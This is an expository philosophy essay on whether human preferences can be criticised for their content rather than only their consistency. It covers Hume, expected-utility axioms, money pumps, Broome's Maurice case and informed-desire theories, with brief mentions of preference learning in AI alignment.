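# Whether there is a principled standard for judging the content of human preferences

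## What it means to judge the content of a preference

A preference is a person's ranking of one thing above another, such as tea above coffee or a quiet job above a well-paid one. Its content is what the person prefers to what, as distinct from how the preference arose or how it fits with the person's other preferences. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether that content can itself be mistaken. Some hold that a critic can fault only how a person's preferences fit together and how well the person pursues them. Others hold that some things are more worth wanting than others, and that people can get this wrong without any error of fact or logic.

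Suppose Ruth smokes twenty cigarettes a day and would rather go on smoking than have the better health she could expect if she stopped. Her doctor thinks she is making a mistake, which could mean several different things.

### Preferences and their kinds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. "Subjective" means that the evaluation belongs to someone, so "Ruth prefers smoking" is a different claim from "smoking is better". "Comparative" means that the evaluation compares one thing with another. Ruth also wants to be healthy, and ranks health below cigarettes only because she cannot have both.

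Daniel Hausman argued in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* that preferences in economics are also total, meaning that they take into account everything the person considers relevant. Ruth may rank cigarettes higher for enjoyment and health higher for her children's sake; her total preference is her ranking after weighing both. Hausman defended this reading again in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024), after Erik Angner had denied in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that economics needs an explicit definition of this sort. The total reading is the useful one for judging content, because a critic who attacks only Ruth's ranking by enjoyment may be attacking something she has already weighed against other considerations.

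Ruth's preference can show in what she does, in what she says, or in what she concludes after thinking it over. An observer infers a revealed preference from choice. On the simplest rule, if Ruth smokes when she could quit, she is taken to prefer smoking at least as much as quitting. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states, but most economists have not gone that far. Choices also depend on beliefs. If Ruth thinks her brand is harmless, her daily purchase doesn't show how she ranks smoking against health, because she doesn't believe she is giving up any health.

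A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation*, recounts how economists use surveys to learn people's preferences for things that shops don't sell, such as a lower risk of accidents. But the answers change with how the question is asked. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* describes gambling studies by Slovic and Lichtenstein in which participants chose one gamble over another, then put a higher price on the one they had rejected.

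A considered preference is the ranking Ruth reaches on reflection. Philosophers often go further and define an idealised preference, which in Richard Arneson's version is what a person would prefer after thorough deliberation "with full pertinent information, in a calm mood, while thinking clearly". Such a preference is hypothetical, and perhaps nobody ever holds it. Ruth might buy a pack of cigarettes every morning, tell an interviewer that she wants to quit, and decide on reflection that the pleasure is worth the risk. A critic has to decide which of these rankings to judge.

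It also matters why Ruth wants the cigarettes. If she smokes to keep her weight down, her preference is instrumental, and a better means to that end could replace the cigarettes. If she wants the taste and the ten minutes on the back step for their own sake, her preference is intrinsic. Instrumental preferences are easy to criticise because a means can fail. The dispute is mostly about whether anyone can criticise intrinsic ones.

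### Beliefs, fit, origin and content

Ruth's doctor might simply be judging her beliefs. If she thinks that filters remove the danger and the doctor corrects her, she may stop smoking, much as a person who no longer believes that fluoride prevents cavities may lose interest in fluoride toothpaste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites John Broome for the idea that this is really criticism of a false belief, not of a preference. On the separate question of how much behaviour beliefs could explain, George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that even addiction needs no change in a person's underlying preferences, only changes in information, prices and income.

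Ruth might instead have her facts straight but hold preferences that conflict. She could prefer smoking to chewing gum, gum to doing nothing, and doing nothing to smoking, so that for every option there is another she prefers. A more familiar conflict arises if she is an addict who prefers smoking but would also prefer not to have that preference. Philosophers call a preference about a preference a second-order preference. A critic can point out this conflict without taking any view of tobacco, but the conflict alone does not settle which preference should change, since Ruth could resolve it either by quitting or by no longer minding that she prefers to smoke.

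The doctor might instead object to how the preference arose. Ruth started smoking at fourteen because the people she admired smoked, and then she became addicted to nicotine. Critics object in the same way to adaptive preferences, which have shifted toward what is available because other options are out of reach. A preference's origin can also matter to the person who has it. Elijah Millgram imagines a car salesman who trains himself to like the useless extras he sells. After he loses the job, a dealer offers him a car with all of them, and he chooses not to act on his liking for them because he remembers how he acquired it.

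Still, a bad origin does not prove bad content. In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham separated the motive that causes an act from the ground that would justify an onlooker in approving of it. He noted that antipathy can cause an act with good effects and still be a poor ground for action. By the same reasoning, running may be worth doing even if someone takes it up out of vanity.

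Suppose Ruth knows the risks of smoking, her preferences are consistent, she is content to have them, and she took up smoking as an adult after some thought. She still ranks cigarettes above the years she will probably lose. Anyone who still thinks she is mistaken is judging the content of her preference.

Ruth's attitude to time shows how fine the line between fit and content can be. Suppose she prefers a cigarette tonight to a small gain in health tomorrow, but prefers the gain when she imagines the same choice a year from now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same pattern with apples: one today over two tomorrow, but two in 51 days over one in 50. No constant discount rate produces that pattern, so on the usual economic model a critic can object to the fit between her preferences. If she instead discounts at a constant rate and simply cares less about being seventy than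 about being forty, her preferences are consistent. John Rawls would still have objected to their content, because he thought a mere difference in time gives nobody a rational ground for caring less about part of their own life. Philosophers contest that objection. On a view associated with Derek Parfit, a person is a succession of overlapping selves, and Ruth may be as free to discount the preferences of her seventy-year-old self as those of a stranger.

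### What a principled standard would have to do

A standard for content is a test for sorting preferences into better and worse ones. A principled standard must do more than restate the judge's own tastes. Bentham, who made happiness the measure of right action, attacked what he called the principle of sympathy and antipathy, by which a person condemns whatever he feels disposed to condemn. He denied that this was a principle at all, because people expect a principle to point out "some external consideration" that can guide their feelings of approval. If Ruth's doctor merely finds smoking disgusting, that disgust is no argument against her. This requirement is hard to meet. Bentham himself opened the same chapter by arguing that if utility is the right principle, every principle that departs from it is wrong, which won't persuade anyone who doubts the premise.

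People should also not choose a standard for the verdicts it gives. Some philosophers measure a person's good by what she would want if she were better informed. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) reports David Enoch's charge that they add the information to reach answers they already believed on other grounds. Sobel replies that the information has an independent purpose, which is to give the person an accurate idea of what each option would be like. He compares it to a careful test of ice-cream flavours, in which the tasters cleanse their palates between samples and the designer does not peek at the answer. Enoch maintains the charge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Whoever is right about that theory, the doctor should, like the test's designer, be willing to accept the standard before learning what it implies about cigarettes.

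A standard must also yield definite verdicts in real cases. Expected utility theory, the usual theory of rational choice under risk, does this badly. Sugden points out that many different orderings satisfy its axioms and that nothing in the theory picks out one of them as correct, so Ruth could pass whether she ranks smoking first or last. The difficulty with idealised preferences is that there seems to be no easy way to work out from Ruth's present preferences and circumstances what she would want in the ideal state. A standard need not settle every question. A person may be unable to say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda, and perhaps there is no answer. But a standard that couldn't settle a more ordinary question, such as whether to give up smoking, would be of little use to a doctor.

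Finally, the standard should connect in some way with the attitudes or feelings of the person judged. Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* starts from Peter Railton's remark that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" if that good could fail to engage the person at all. Fanciullo's example is Ann, whose job bores her, whose family manipulates her and whose religion shames her. It seems absurd to insist that these things are good for Ann in themselves because they are good for most people. Philosophers disagree about how strong the connection must be. Dale Dorsey holds a strict view, that a thing is good for someone only if she values it. Fanciullo objects that infants and cats value nothing in this sense, though health is surely good for them, and he requires only some positive feeling in connection with the thing. For Ruth, that would mean finding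 something about health that she would enjoy, such as climbing the stairs without stopping.

These demands conflict. A standard has authority over Ruth because it is linked to her own attitudes, but those attitudes are what the doctor wants to judge. If the link is close, nearly anything she settles on will meet the standard, including smoking. If there is no link, the doctor can condemn smoking outright, but Ruth may fairly ask what the verdict has to do with her. Fanciullo shows that the link also causes trouble for any standard meant to hold for everybody. Under the strict version of the link, one eccentric who does not value pleasure is enough to refute the theory that pleasure is good for everyone, and the same is true of friendship.

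A standard that gives definite verdicts is also hard to protect against rigging. Part of Sobel's defence is that nobody can know much about what a highly idealised person would want, so a cheat would have picked a more predictable procedure. That is a fair reply to the charge of cheating, but it implies that the theory is hard to apply. To get a usable verdict on Ruth, someone must decide how much she learns and how vividly, including whether she spends a day on a cancer ward and whether she also spends an afternoon with a contented 90-year-old smoker. The judge's own tastes can influence each decision. The surest way to prevent this is to require only consistency, but that leaves the judge almost no basis for assessing a preference for cigarettes.

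### Advising, measuring and overriding

How much a standard has to achieve depends on its use. A doctor who advises Ruth leaves the decision with her, so a debatable standard may be good enough, provided it gives her something she can recognise as a reason. An official who measures her welfare may never interfere with her choices, but needs a figure that can be compared with other people's. Someone who overrides her choice by taking the cigarettes away needs more than a correct judgement that her preference is mistaken, because one can think it mistaken and still think it is her business.

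Measuring welfare is also a separate task from explaining choice. Hausman mostly defends how economists use preferences to explain and predict behaviour, but criticises attempts to define welfare by them. One difficulty is that people care about more than themselves. If Ruth went on smoking to keep a dying brother company, that preference would guide what she did, but satisfying it might do nothing for her welfare.

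Health economics has an example of a correction that suits one use but fails another. Sugden re-examines a 2001 paper by Bleichrodt, Pinto Prades and Wakker, who wanted to put numbers on states of health. An interviewer can ask what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be as good as living with chronic bronchitis for certain. If the respondent answers 0.8, bronchitis scores 0.8 on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. The interviewer can also start with the 0.8 gamble and ask which state of health, if certain, would be just as good. A consistent respondent would name bronchitis again, but people usually name a better state of health.

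Bleichrodt and his co-authors attributed the gap to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Respondents treat the certain state as something they could lose when the interviewer asks for a probability, but not when the interviewer asks for a state of health. To correct for this, they fitted a model to people's choices, with one parameter for loss aversion and two for the distortion of probabilities. They then set all three parameters to 1, the value at which the model reduces to expected utility theory, and kept the estimated scores.

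Sugden finds no empirical basis for saying that those scores show what the respondents truly prefer. He still thinks the method is defensible as a way to help officials, which he calls regularisation. A public health service has to divide its budget between patients, and officials who want to follow citizens' preferences need figures that do not contradict each other. Two papers of 2003, one by Camerer and colleagues and one by Sunstein and Thaler, instead used evidence of inconsistency to argue that people choose against their own interests and that planners may steer them toward better choices. To justify this, someone has to show that the person was in error, and a mismatch between two answers does not identify which answer was the error. *Be Happy* relays the same worry about nudges, which steer people by changing how options appear, without forbidding any. Their legitimacy depends on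 knowing what people would choose without their biases, and the more biases psychologists find, the less certain that knowledge looks.

### The four answers, and who needs one

If only consistency can be judged, Ruth's ranking is beyond criticism as long as it fits with her other preferences. If better-informed preferences set the standard, she is mistaken when she would rank things differently with full information and clear thinking. Others believe in desire-independent reasons, which are reasons to want something whatever the person now wants, and hold that Ruth is mistaken if her ranking goes against them. Those who appeal to human needs and survival ask whether her preferences secure what she must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not she wants it.

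Doctors face the choice between these answers whenever a patient understands the facts and refuses treatment, because they must decide whether there is anything left to argue about. Governments face it when they tax tobacco or weigh spending on lung disease against other spending. Designers of preference learning systems, which infer what people want from their choices, ratings or words and act on the result, face it too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) stresses that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. It proposes aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people with a stake in it would negotiate, instead of with anyone's preferences as they stand. A shopping assistant that learned only from Ruth's purchases would keep offering her cigarettes. One that learned from what she told the interviewer might offer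 nicotine patches, and its designer would have to decide whether her purchases or her words better showed what she wanted.

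## The view that only consistency can be judged

In 1739 David Hume wrote that a man could prefer "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on his finger without going against reason. He meant that even if something is wrong with a person who has this preference, reason doesn't reveal it. Many economists and decision theorists have since built on this idea a standard under which a critic may check whether a person's preferences are consistent and whether her means suit her ends, but has no grounds for criticising the ends.

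John Broome, in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), divides Hume's followers into two camps. Extreme Humeans think that people can rationally have any combination of preferences. Moderate Humeans agree that no single preference is irrational, but think that some combinations are. They also accept Hume's link between means and ends. If Ruth chews gum or goes walking only to lose weight, and she knows that walking works better, it is irrational for her to prefer the gum. This section examines the moderate view, since an extreme Humean has no standard to offer.

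### Why Hume thought a preference could not be false

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume first argues that reason alone cannot move anyone. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will settle a debt, and the arithmetic influences him only because of that want. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another does not move someone who cares about neither. Hume infers that reason cannot restrain a passion either, because only a contrary impulse could do that and reason cannot produce one. This is the context of his remark that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

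His next argument bears directly on content. A thing can conflict with truth only if it represents something and can therefore get it wrong, as a belief can. Hume says a passion represents nothing. Anger is a condition a man is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, and it isn't a copy of anything, so it can't be a false one. A passion therefore cannot be contrary to truth or reason, and since Hume counts desires among the passions, neither can a preference.

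Hume allows two loose senses in which people call a passion unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, like grief over a death that never happened, or it may lead someone to choose means that won't achieve the end. In both cases he thinks the fault lies in the judgement, and the passion gives way once someone corrects the mistake. He argues that people believe they feel reason fighting passion because they mistake calm passions, such as kindness to children, for reasoning.

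The claim that passions represent nothing looks wrong as stated, since people are angry at someone and a desire for a pear is about a pear. Later philosophers repaired the argument with a comparison from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a shopper carries a list and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the list is wrong, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the shopping. A desire resembles the shopper's list because it is about something but isn't mistaken when the world doesn't match it.

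Even with that repair, the argument shows only that preferences cannot be false. People who think it is a mistake to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger usually mean that the man with this preference is ignoring a very good reason to put up with the scratch, not that he has false beliefs about the world. They would make the same criticism of the imaginary man in Derek Parfit's example, who is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Hume's conclusion follows only if being contrary to reason means being false or resting on something false, which his opponents deny.

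The argument is also awkward for moderate Humeans. If passions represent nothing, three passions that run in a circle do not contradict one another any more than thirst contradicts anger. Hume seems to accept this sort of result, since he says it is not contrary to reason to prefer what one acknowledges to be one's lesser good. A moderate Humean who wants to condemn circular preferences therefore needs a different argument. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) lists the usual ones: that the consistency requirements are intuitively plausible, that they have the same standing as the laws of logic, and that people who break them can be exploited.

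### The axioms, and how little they exclude

The best-known statement of the requirements comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published their theory of choice under risk in 1944. Write A ≽ B for "the person likes A at least as much as B", A ≻ B for "she prefers A to B", and A ~ B for "she is indifferent between them". The letters can stand for sure things or for gambles, and pA + (1−p)C is a gamble that gives A with probability p and otherwise C. There are four axioms:

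- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. She can compare everything with everything.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, for every C and every p above 0. If she prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then for some p strictly between 0 and 1, B ~ pA + (1−p)C. No outcome is so good or so bad that changing its probability makes no difference.

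Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, its utility, such that she ranks gambles by their average utility. If A gives outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ and B gives it with probability qᵢ, then A ≽ B exactly when Σpᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σqᵢu(xᵢ). Her preferences fix these numbers except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. The numbers summarise her ranking, and the theorem doesn't show that they measure pleasure or how good her life is.

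The converse also holds. If someone assigns any numbers to any list of outcomes and ranks gambles by their averages, the resulting preferences satisfy every axiom. The axioms therefore exclude no content. Suppose a man assigns a utility of 0 to a scratched finger, 1 to the destruction of the world, and 2 to an ordinary day with neither. He prefers the destruction of the world to a scratch, and his preferences are consistent. For example, he is indifferent between certain destruction and a coin toss between a scratch and an ordinary day, because ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1.

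### What the money pump proves

The most popular argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, strongly enough to pay $1 for each swap to the option she prefers. She starts with A. A trader offers her C for A and $1, then B for C and $1, then A for B and $1, and she accepts each time. She ends up with A again but $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

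A Humean can use this argument because it relies only on the agent's own preferences. Nobody has to know what A, B and C are, or whether they are worth wanting. The agent prefers A with her money to A without it, yet she has knowingly paid to go from the first to the second.

The money-pump argument proves less than people sometimes claim. A person with circular preferences loses money only if a trader knows her preferences and keeps coming back, and she fails to see where the offers lead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites work by Laibson and Yariv (2007) on how competitive markets protect people whose preferences break the axioms. Someone who never meets such a trader has no practical reason to change her preferences. The argument also doesn't show which preference is bad. Reversing any one of her three preferences would break the circle, so she cannot learn from the argument whether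 A is better than B. The man who would sacrifice the world for his finger has a transitive ranking, so the trader cannot exploit him.

Completeness is harder to defend. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* is about AI systems, but its argument concerns rational agents in general. It starts from a money-pump argument for completeness by Johan Gustafsson (2022), who then uses completeness to derive the other three axioms. Such a pump can work on a student who cannot rank a career in law against one in music, even if the law job pays £1,000 more. She holds an offer from a law firm that includes the extra £1,000. She swaps it for a place in an orchestra, since she doesn't prefer the law job, and then swaps the orchestra for the same law job without the £1,000, since she doesn't prefer the orchestra either. She ends up with a plainly worse offer than the one she started with.

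Elliott Thornley (2023) pointed out that she can avoid this without ranking the careers, by refusing any offer that she likes less than something she has already turned down. If she has given up law with the £1,000, she won't take law without it. Sami Petersen (2023) turned this reply into a formal rule of choice and argued that people with incomplete preferences who follow it are safe from money pumps. Gustafsson's argument depends on decision-tree separability, the principle that the options someone has passed up should not affect what it is rational for her to choose now. The student's rule breaks that principle, but she seems to have little reason to mind if remembering what she turned down saves her the £1,000.

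Thornley takes no position on whether rationality requires the axioms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and conclude that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. They cite Steele and Stefánsson (2020) for a weaker requirement that many decision theorists accept, that a person's preferences be coherently extendible. This means she may leave gaps in her preferences as long as she could fill them without contradicting herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also raise a practical objection, based on a result by Camara (2022), that for a large class of utility functions nobody can work out in a reasonable time which choices would comply with the axioms. Someone determined to comply might have to give up even roughly pursuing what she cares about.

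A moderate Humean can accept most of this. She can give up completeness, keep transitivity, and tell the student that it is fine to be undecided about music. But by her standard she can then criticize even fewer people.

### The economists' case for leaving tastes alone

Economists usually reach a similar position by starting from consumer sovereignty, the idea that consumers' own choices should decide what an economy produces. The economist William Hutt popularised the phrase in the 1930s. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, says that welfare economists move almost without noticing from this idea to the claim that whatever a person prefers is better for her. He thinks this is a mistake, because the good arguments for letting people choose are liberal ones about how to organise society, and they don't support any theory of what is good for people.

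Broome's example is a river valley that will soon flood. The river will breach its dikes on one side or the other, ruining half the farmers, and the rest will grow rich because they have lost their competitors. The government could prevent this with engineering works, paid for by a tax that would leave every farmer modestly prosperous. Broome asks readers to imagine ruin bad enough that they agree the works are better. He then supposes that every farmer optimistically expects the river to flood the side opposite their own.

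If, for illustration, ruin has a value of 0, modest prosperity 7 and riches 10, a farmer who thinks she has an 80 per cent chance of escaping the flood expects 8 without the works, so she opposes them. So do all her neighbours on both banks, although the average result without the works will be 5. Broome insists that none of them need be irrational or ill informed, because a one-off flood has no objectively correct probability. He is inclined to say that the government should respect the unanimous vote and not carry out the works, even though carrying them out would be better.

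The farmers' case shows that someone can believe people should be allowed to decide and still think they chose the worse option. Consumer sovereignty is therefore compatible with almost any view about the content of preferences, and gives the consistency standard little support. The case doesn't show that anyone's intrinsic preferences are mistaken, because the farmers disagree about probabilities.

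Stigler and Becker's 1977 paper also gives advice about how to explain choices, although its title is the Latin maxim that there is no disputing about tastes. It proposes that economists explain even addiction without supposing that underlying tastes change. This advice doesn't help them judge whether cigarettes are worth wanting.

Robert Sugden keeps consumer sovereignty but drops the demand for consistency. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he proposed judging an economy by what people have the opportunity to get rather than by how well the results satisfy their preferences. A person has more opportunity if she can get everything she could before and something else, however erratically she chooses. Sugden argued that competitive markets do well by this test even when people's preferences are incoherent, because traders look for any exchange that someone is willing to pay for.

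This is a more thorough liberalism than the moderate Humean's, and it avoids having to work out which of two conflicting answers reflects what someone really wants. It works less well for people who would like fewer options. Ruth might be glad if the corner shop refused to sell her cigarettes, yet a simple comparison of options would count this as a lost opportunity. The comparison also can't rank two menus when each contains something the other lacks. But Sugden wasn't trying to judge what people want, and his approach shows that a liberal can protect people's choices without asking them to be consistent.

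### Broome's case of Maurice

The most serious objection to the moderate view is that the consistency standard cannot work without a judgement about content. Broome makes this objection using the case of Maurice, who can spend a holiday at home, in Rome or mountaineering. Maurice prefers home to Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. Choosing Rome over the mountains strikes him as cultured, but he thinks staying at home instead of mountaineering would be cowardly, so he prefers mountaineering to home. His preferences therefore form a cycle.

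Yet Maurice's explanation makes sense. The natural response is to treat staying at home as two options, Hr when the alternative is Rome and Hm when the alternative is the mountains. His ranking is then Hr ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hm, which has no cycle. Philosophers call this reindividuation, and it is often reasonable. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recounts Amartya Sen's example of a guest who takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the only other fruit is the big one. Taking the last big apple from a host when only a small apple is left is a different act from taking it when there is an orange.

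But anyone can make the same move. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, for no reason anyone can understand. She can say that A when the alternative is B is a different option from A when the alternative is C. Her preferences then contain no cycle. If she may always do this, transitivity rules out no pattern of choice.

Transitivity still requires Maurice to prefer Hr to M, but nobody can offer him that choice, because once the mountains are available, staying at home becomes Hm. So the axiom now applies only to preferences he could never act on. Broome uses "practical preferences" to mean preferences between things a person could actually choose between, and concludes that, on the Humean view, rationality does not constrain them at all.

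The money pump doesn't help here. Suppose Maurice is at home and a trader offers him the mountains for 1, then Rome for 1, then home again for 1. He accepts each time and ends up at home, 3 poorer. If staying at home is the same option throughout, he has paid 3 for nothing. But if staying at home after turning down Rome is different from staying at home after turning down the mountains, he has paid 3 to avoid being a coward, and he may think that was worth the money. As Filipović notes, money-pump arguments work against such a person only if we assume that his options are properly described as goods he can exchange.

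Broome thinks transitivity constrains preferences only if we limit which differences between outcomes count. One way is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Another is to let people describe outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between outcomes that have no such difference. Both ways limit the content of preferences, because they require saying that certain differences cannot rationally matter. A moderate Humean rejects any such limit, so Broome concludes that she must either become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

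Broome's own standard is whether the difference affects how good the outcome is. If it really is cowardly to stay at home rather than face the mountains, then staying at home is worse in that case, and Maurice is entitled to his preferences. Filipović shows that this standard is hard to apply. Suppose Maurice is no longer worried about cowardice, but knows that if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly watching it after refusing to climb one. It is unclear whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse in the way that cowardice does. Broome would apparently need a list of which feelings count. This is a difficulty for his standard, but it doesn't vindicate the Humean, who also needs a way to tell a sensible redescription from an excuse.

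### Humean replies

James Dreier (1996) tried to find the limit in Maurice's other preferences. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he would prefer staying at home to mountaineering if staying at home involved no cowardice, as when the alternative is Rome. If he would, his preferences form a genuine order. If Maurice had never noticed the cycle, or had noticed it but didn't care how one option related to the other, his preferences are irrational. This approach is Humean in spirit, because only Maurice's own attitudes count against him.

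Mamou objects that sensible people can fail the test. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same cycle for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because Italy is her country's old rival, and knowing that she could have stayed at home makes her homesick there. Rome is the option that changes for her, so asking about home doesn't reveal her reason. Dreier could test every option this way, but Mauricette would then have to consult a long list of impossible choices before calling herself rational.

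Filipović has the opposite worry, that the test passes people it shouldn't. His example is Herb, who wants only a high return from his shares, yet prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer but likes it when the alternative is Renault. He may well have all the hypothetical preferences that Dreier asks for, but his choices look just as circular.

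Mamou's own defence is that Broome asks too much of decision theory. The theory starts from a description of the options and assumes that it includes everything the person cares about. Maurice may call either the three-option or the four-option description complete, but not both. He is irrational if the three-option description is complete, but not if the four-option one is. Choosing the right description is a task for a separate theory, so a moderate Humean need not answer Broome within decision theory.

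An experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1981) shows why that choice matters. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most subjects preferred a programme that would save 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. But when the experimenters described the certain result as 400 deaths, most preferred the gamble. Psychologists usually treat the two answers as inconsistent. Mamou observes that this presupposes the subjects regard being saved and not dying as the same outcome. Most of them would probably agree that they do if someone pointed it out, and they would then be inconsistent by their own standard, but a subject who insisted that the difference mattered to him would be consistent.

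Mamou admits that his defence leaves the general problem open, since an anti-Humean can raise it again about the separate theory. Filipović argues that if the person's own concerns determine what counts as a separate option, the concerns that led him to rank Fiat in two places will also lead him to count it as two options. If something else determines it, the Humean is relying on a judgement about which concerns are good enough. Filipović would rather stop splitting options and accept that transitivity binds people in only some areas of life. That would let a critic excuse Maurice while condemning Herb, but it means giving up consistency as a universal test.

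Perhaps a Humean should treat consistency as a tool for self-criticism. Maurice can ask himself whether he really minds looking like a coward or has just made that up to excuse inconsistent preferences, and he can discover the inconsistency without anyone telling him what is worth wanting. An outsider can ask him the same question, but has to rely on him to answer honestly.

Hume's original test about means and ends also handles Herb's case better than transitivity does. The return on Fiat shares doesn't depend on which other shares are on offer. If Herb wants only return, at least one of his preferences picks a worse means to it, and a critic can point this out without settling how many options he has. But the test can't fault the man who values his finger above the world, because he doesn't want to protect his finger as a means to anything else.

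## The view that better-informed preferences set the standard

Ruth's smoking meets the consistency standard as long as her preferences fit together. But people often look back and say they wanted the wrong thing, and they seldom mean that their preferences were inconsistent. Some philosophers and economists explain this by comparing what a person wants with what she would want if she knew more and thought more clearly. On their view, Ruth is mistaken if she would rank cigarettes lower if she were better informed. The standard is still her own, because it depends on what she would want, but she can fail to meet it.

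### Wrong by one's own standard

*Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post about moral relativism, gives a reason to distinguish having an attitude from being right to have it. If disapproving of an act were enough to make it wrong for you, none of your moral attitudes could be mistaken, and there would be no point in reflecting on them. A similar problem arises if whatever Ruth wants is good for her just because she wants it. She could still work out where to buy cigarettes cheaply, but she couldn't sensibly wonder whether they were worth having.

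Moderate Humeans already let a critic correct false beliefs. But a person can lack information without believing anything false. Sobel imagines having no desire for pineapple, though he would love the taste if he tried it. Ruth may be in the same position with illness. She can recite the odds of emphysema, but she has never been too breathless to climb the stairs, and that experience might change even what she wants for its own sake.

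Sobel traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, who rejected Bentham's view that a person's good consists in pleasure. Under Mill's test of competent judges, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option does more for her well-being, whatever else is true of it.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how quickly the requirements for an informed preference grow. On the simplest theory, something is good for me if and only if I desire it. This fails when I want a drug whose long-term effects I don't know, so the theorist requires that I have information about the drug and its alternatives, and that I can understand it. Even then, I may know a great deal about two films without knowing how either would affect me, so I must also have experienced the options. I must also be good at choosing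 means to my ends. Something is now good for me if I would desire it after experiencing every life open to me, with full information and the intelligence to take it in. The person who had done all this may have little in common with me. In Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned to love proving theorems. That self's desire to work on a hard problem is little evidence of what would make the labourer's life go well.

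### From Brandt's therapy to Yudkowsky's extrapolation

Richard Brandt kept the improved person fairly close to the actual one. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive or arise from "cognitive psychotherapy", a process in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at suitable moments, while nobody rewards or blames her for what she comes to want. Brandt relied on the psychology of conditioning. For example, if Ruth likes cigarettes partly because at fourteen she associated them with people she admired, the liking should weaken as she keeps reminding herself that smoking didn't make them admirable.

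Brandt counts only the facts available in the person's own time, so he doesn't have to imagine someone who knows everything. But then a smoker in 1930, whose doctor knew little about lung cancer, was making no mistake. A desire also passes Brandt's test if early conditioning has fixed it too firmly for facts to change it. And picturing facts vividly can distort a desire as well as inform it. Allan Gibbard observed that a man who vividly pictured his companions' insides might lose his wish to dine with them, which hardly shows that the wish was irrational.

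Peter Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), distinguished a fully informed version of a person from the actual person whose good is in question. A 2012 post on the forum LessWrong by crazy88 and a co-author illustrates why with a man who wants to see a film. He should look up the times, but a fully informed version of him already knows them and so has no desire to look. Railton therefore identified a person's good with "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. An informed Ruth who did not crave nicotine would not need patches, but she might want the actual Ruth to want them. Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), calls this informed self the Ideal Advisor.

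Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) is about what people have reason to do, which may include more than looking after themselves. The fully rational self he describes has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and also revises her desires to make them more coherent and unified. She too advises her actual self. In a case Smith borrowed from Gary Watson, a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A fully rational player would feel no such rage and would walk over to shake hands. But the actual player might lash out if he got that close, so his rational self would want him to leave. Smith also claimed, more boldly than Railton, that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances, and that without such convergence there would be no reasons of the kind he was describing.

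The economist John Harsanyi wanted to add up preferences across a whole society. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from their true preferences, which they would hold if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in the right frame of mind to choose rationally. He included only true preferences in what he called social utility.

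In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea to everyone collectively. He proposed that the first very powerful AI system should follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together". Under his proposal, the system would act on the wishes on which these extrapolations agree.

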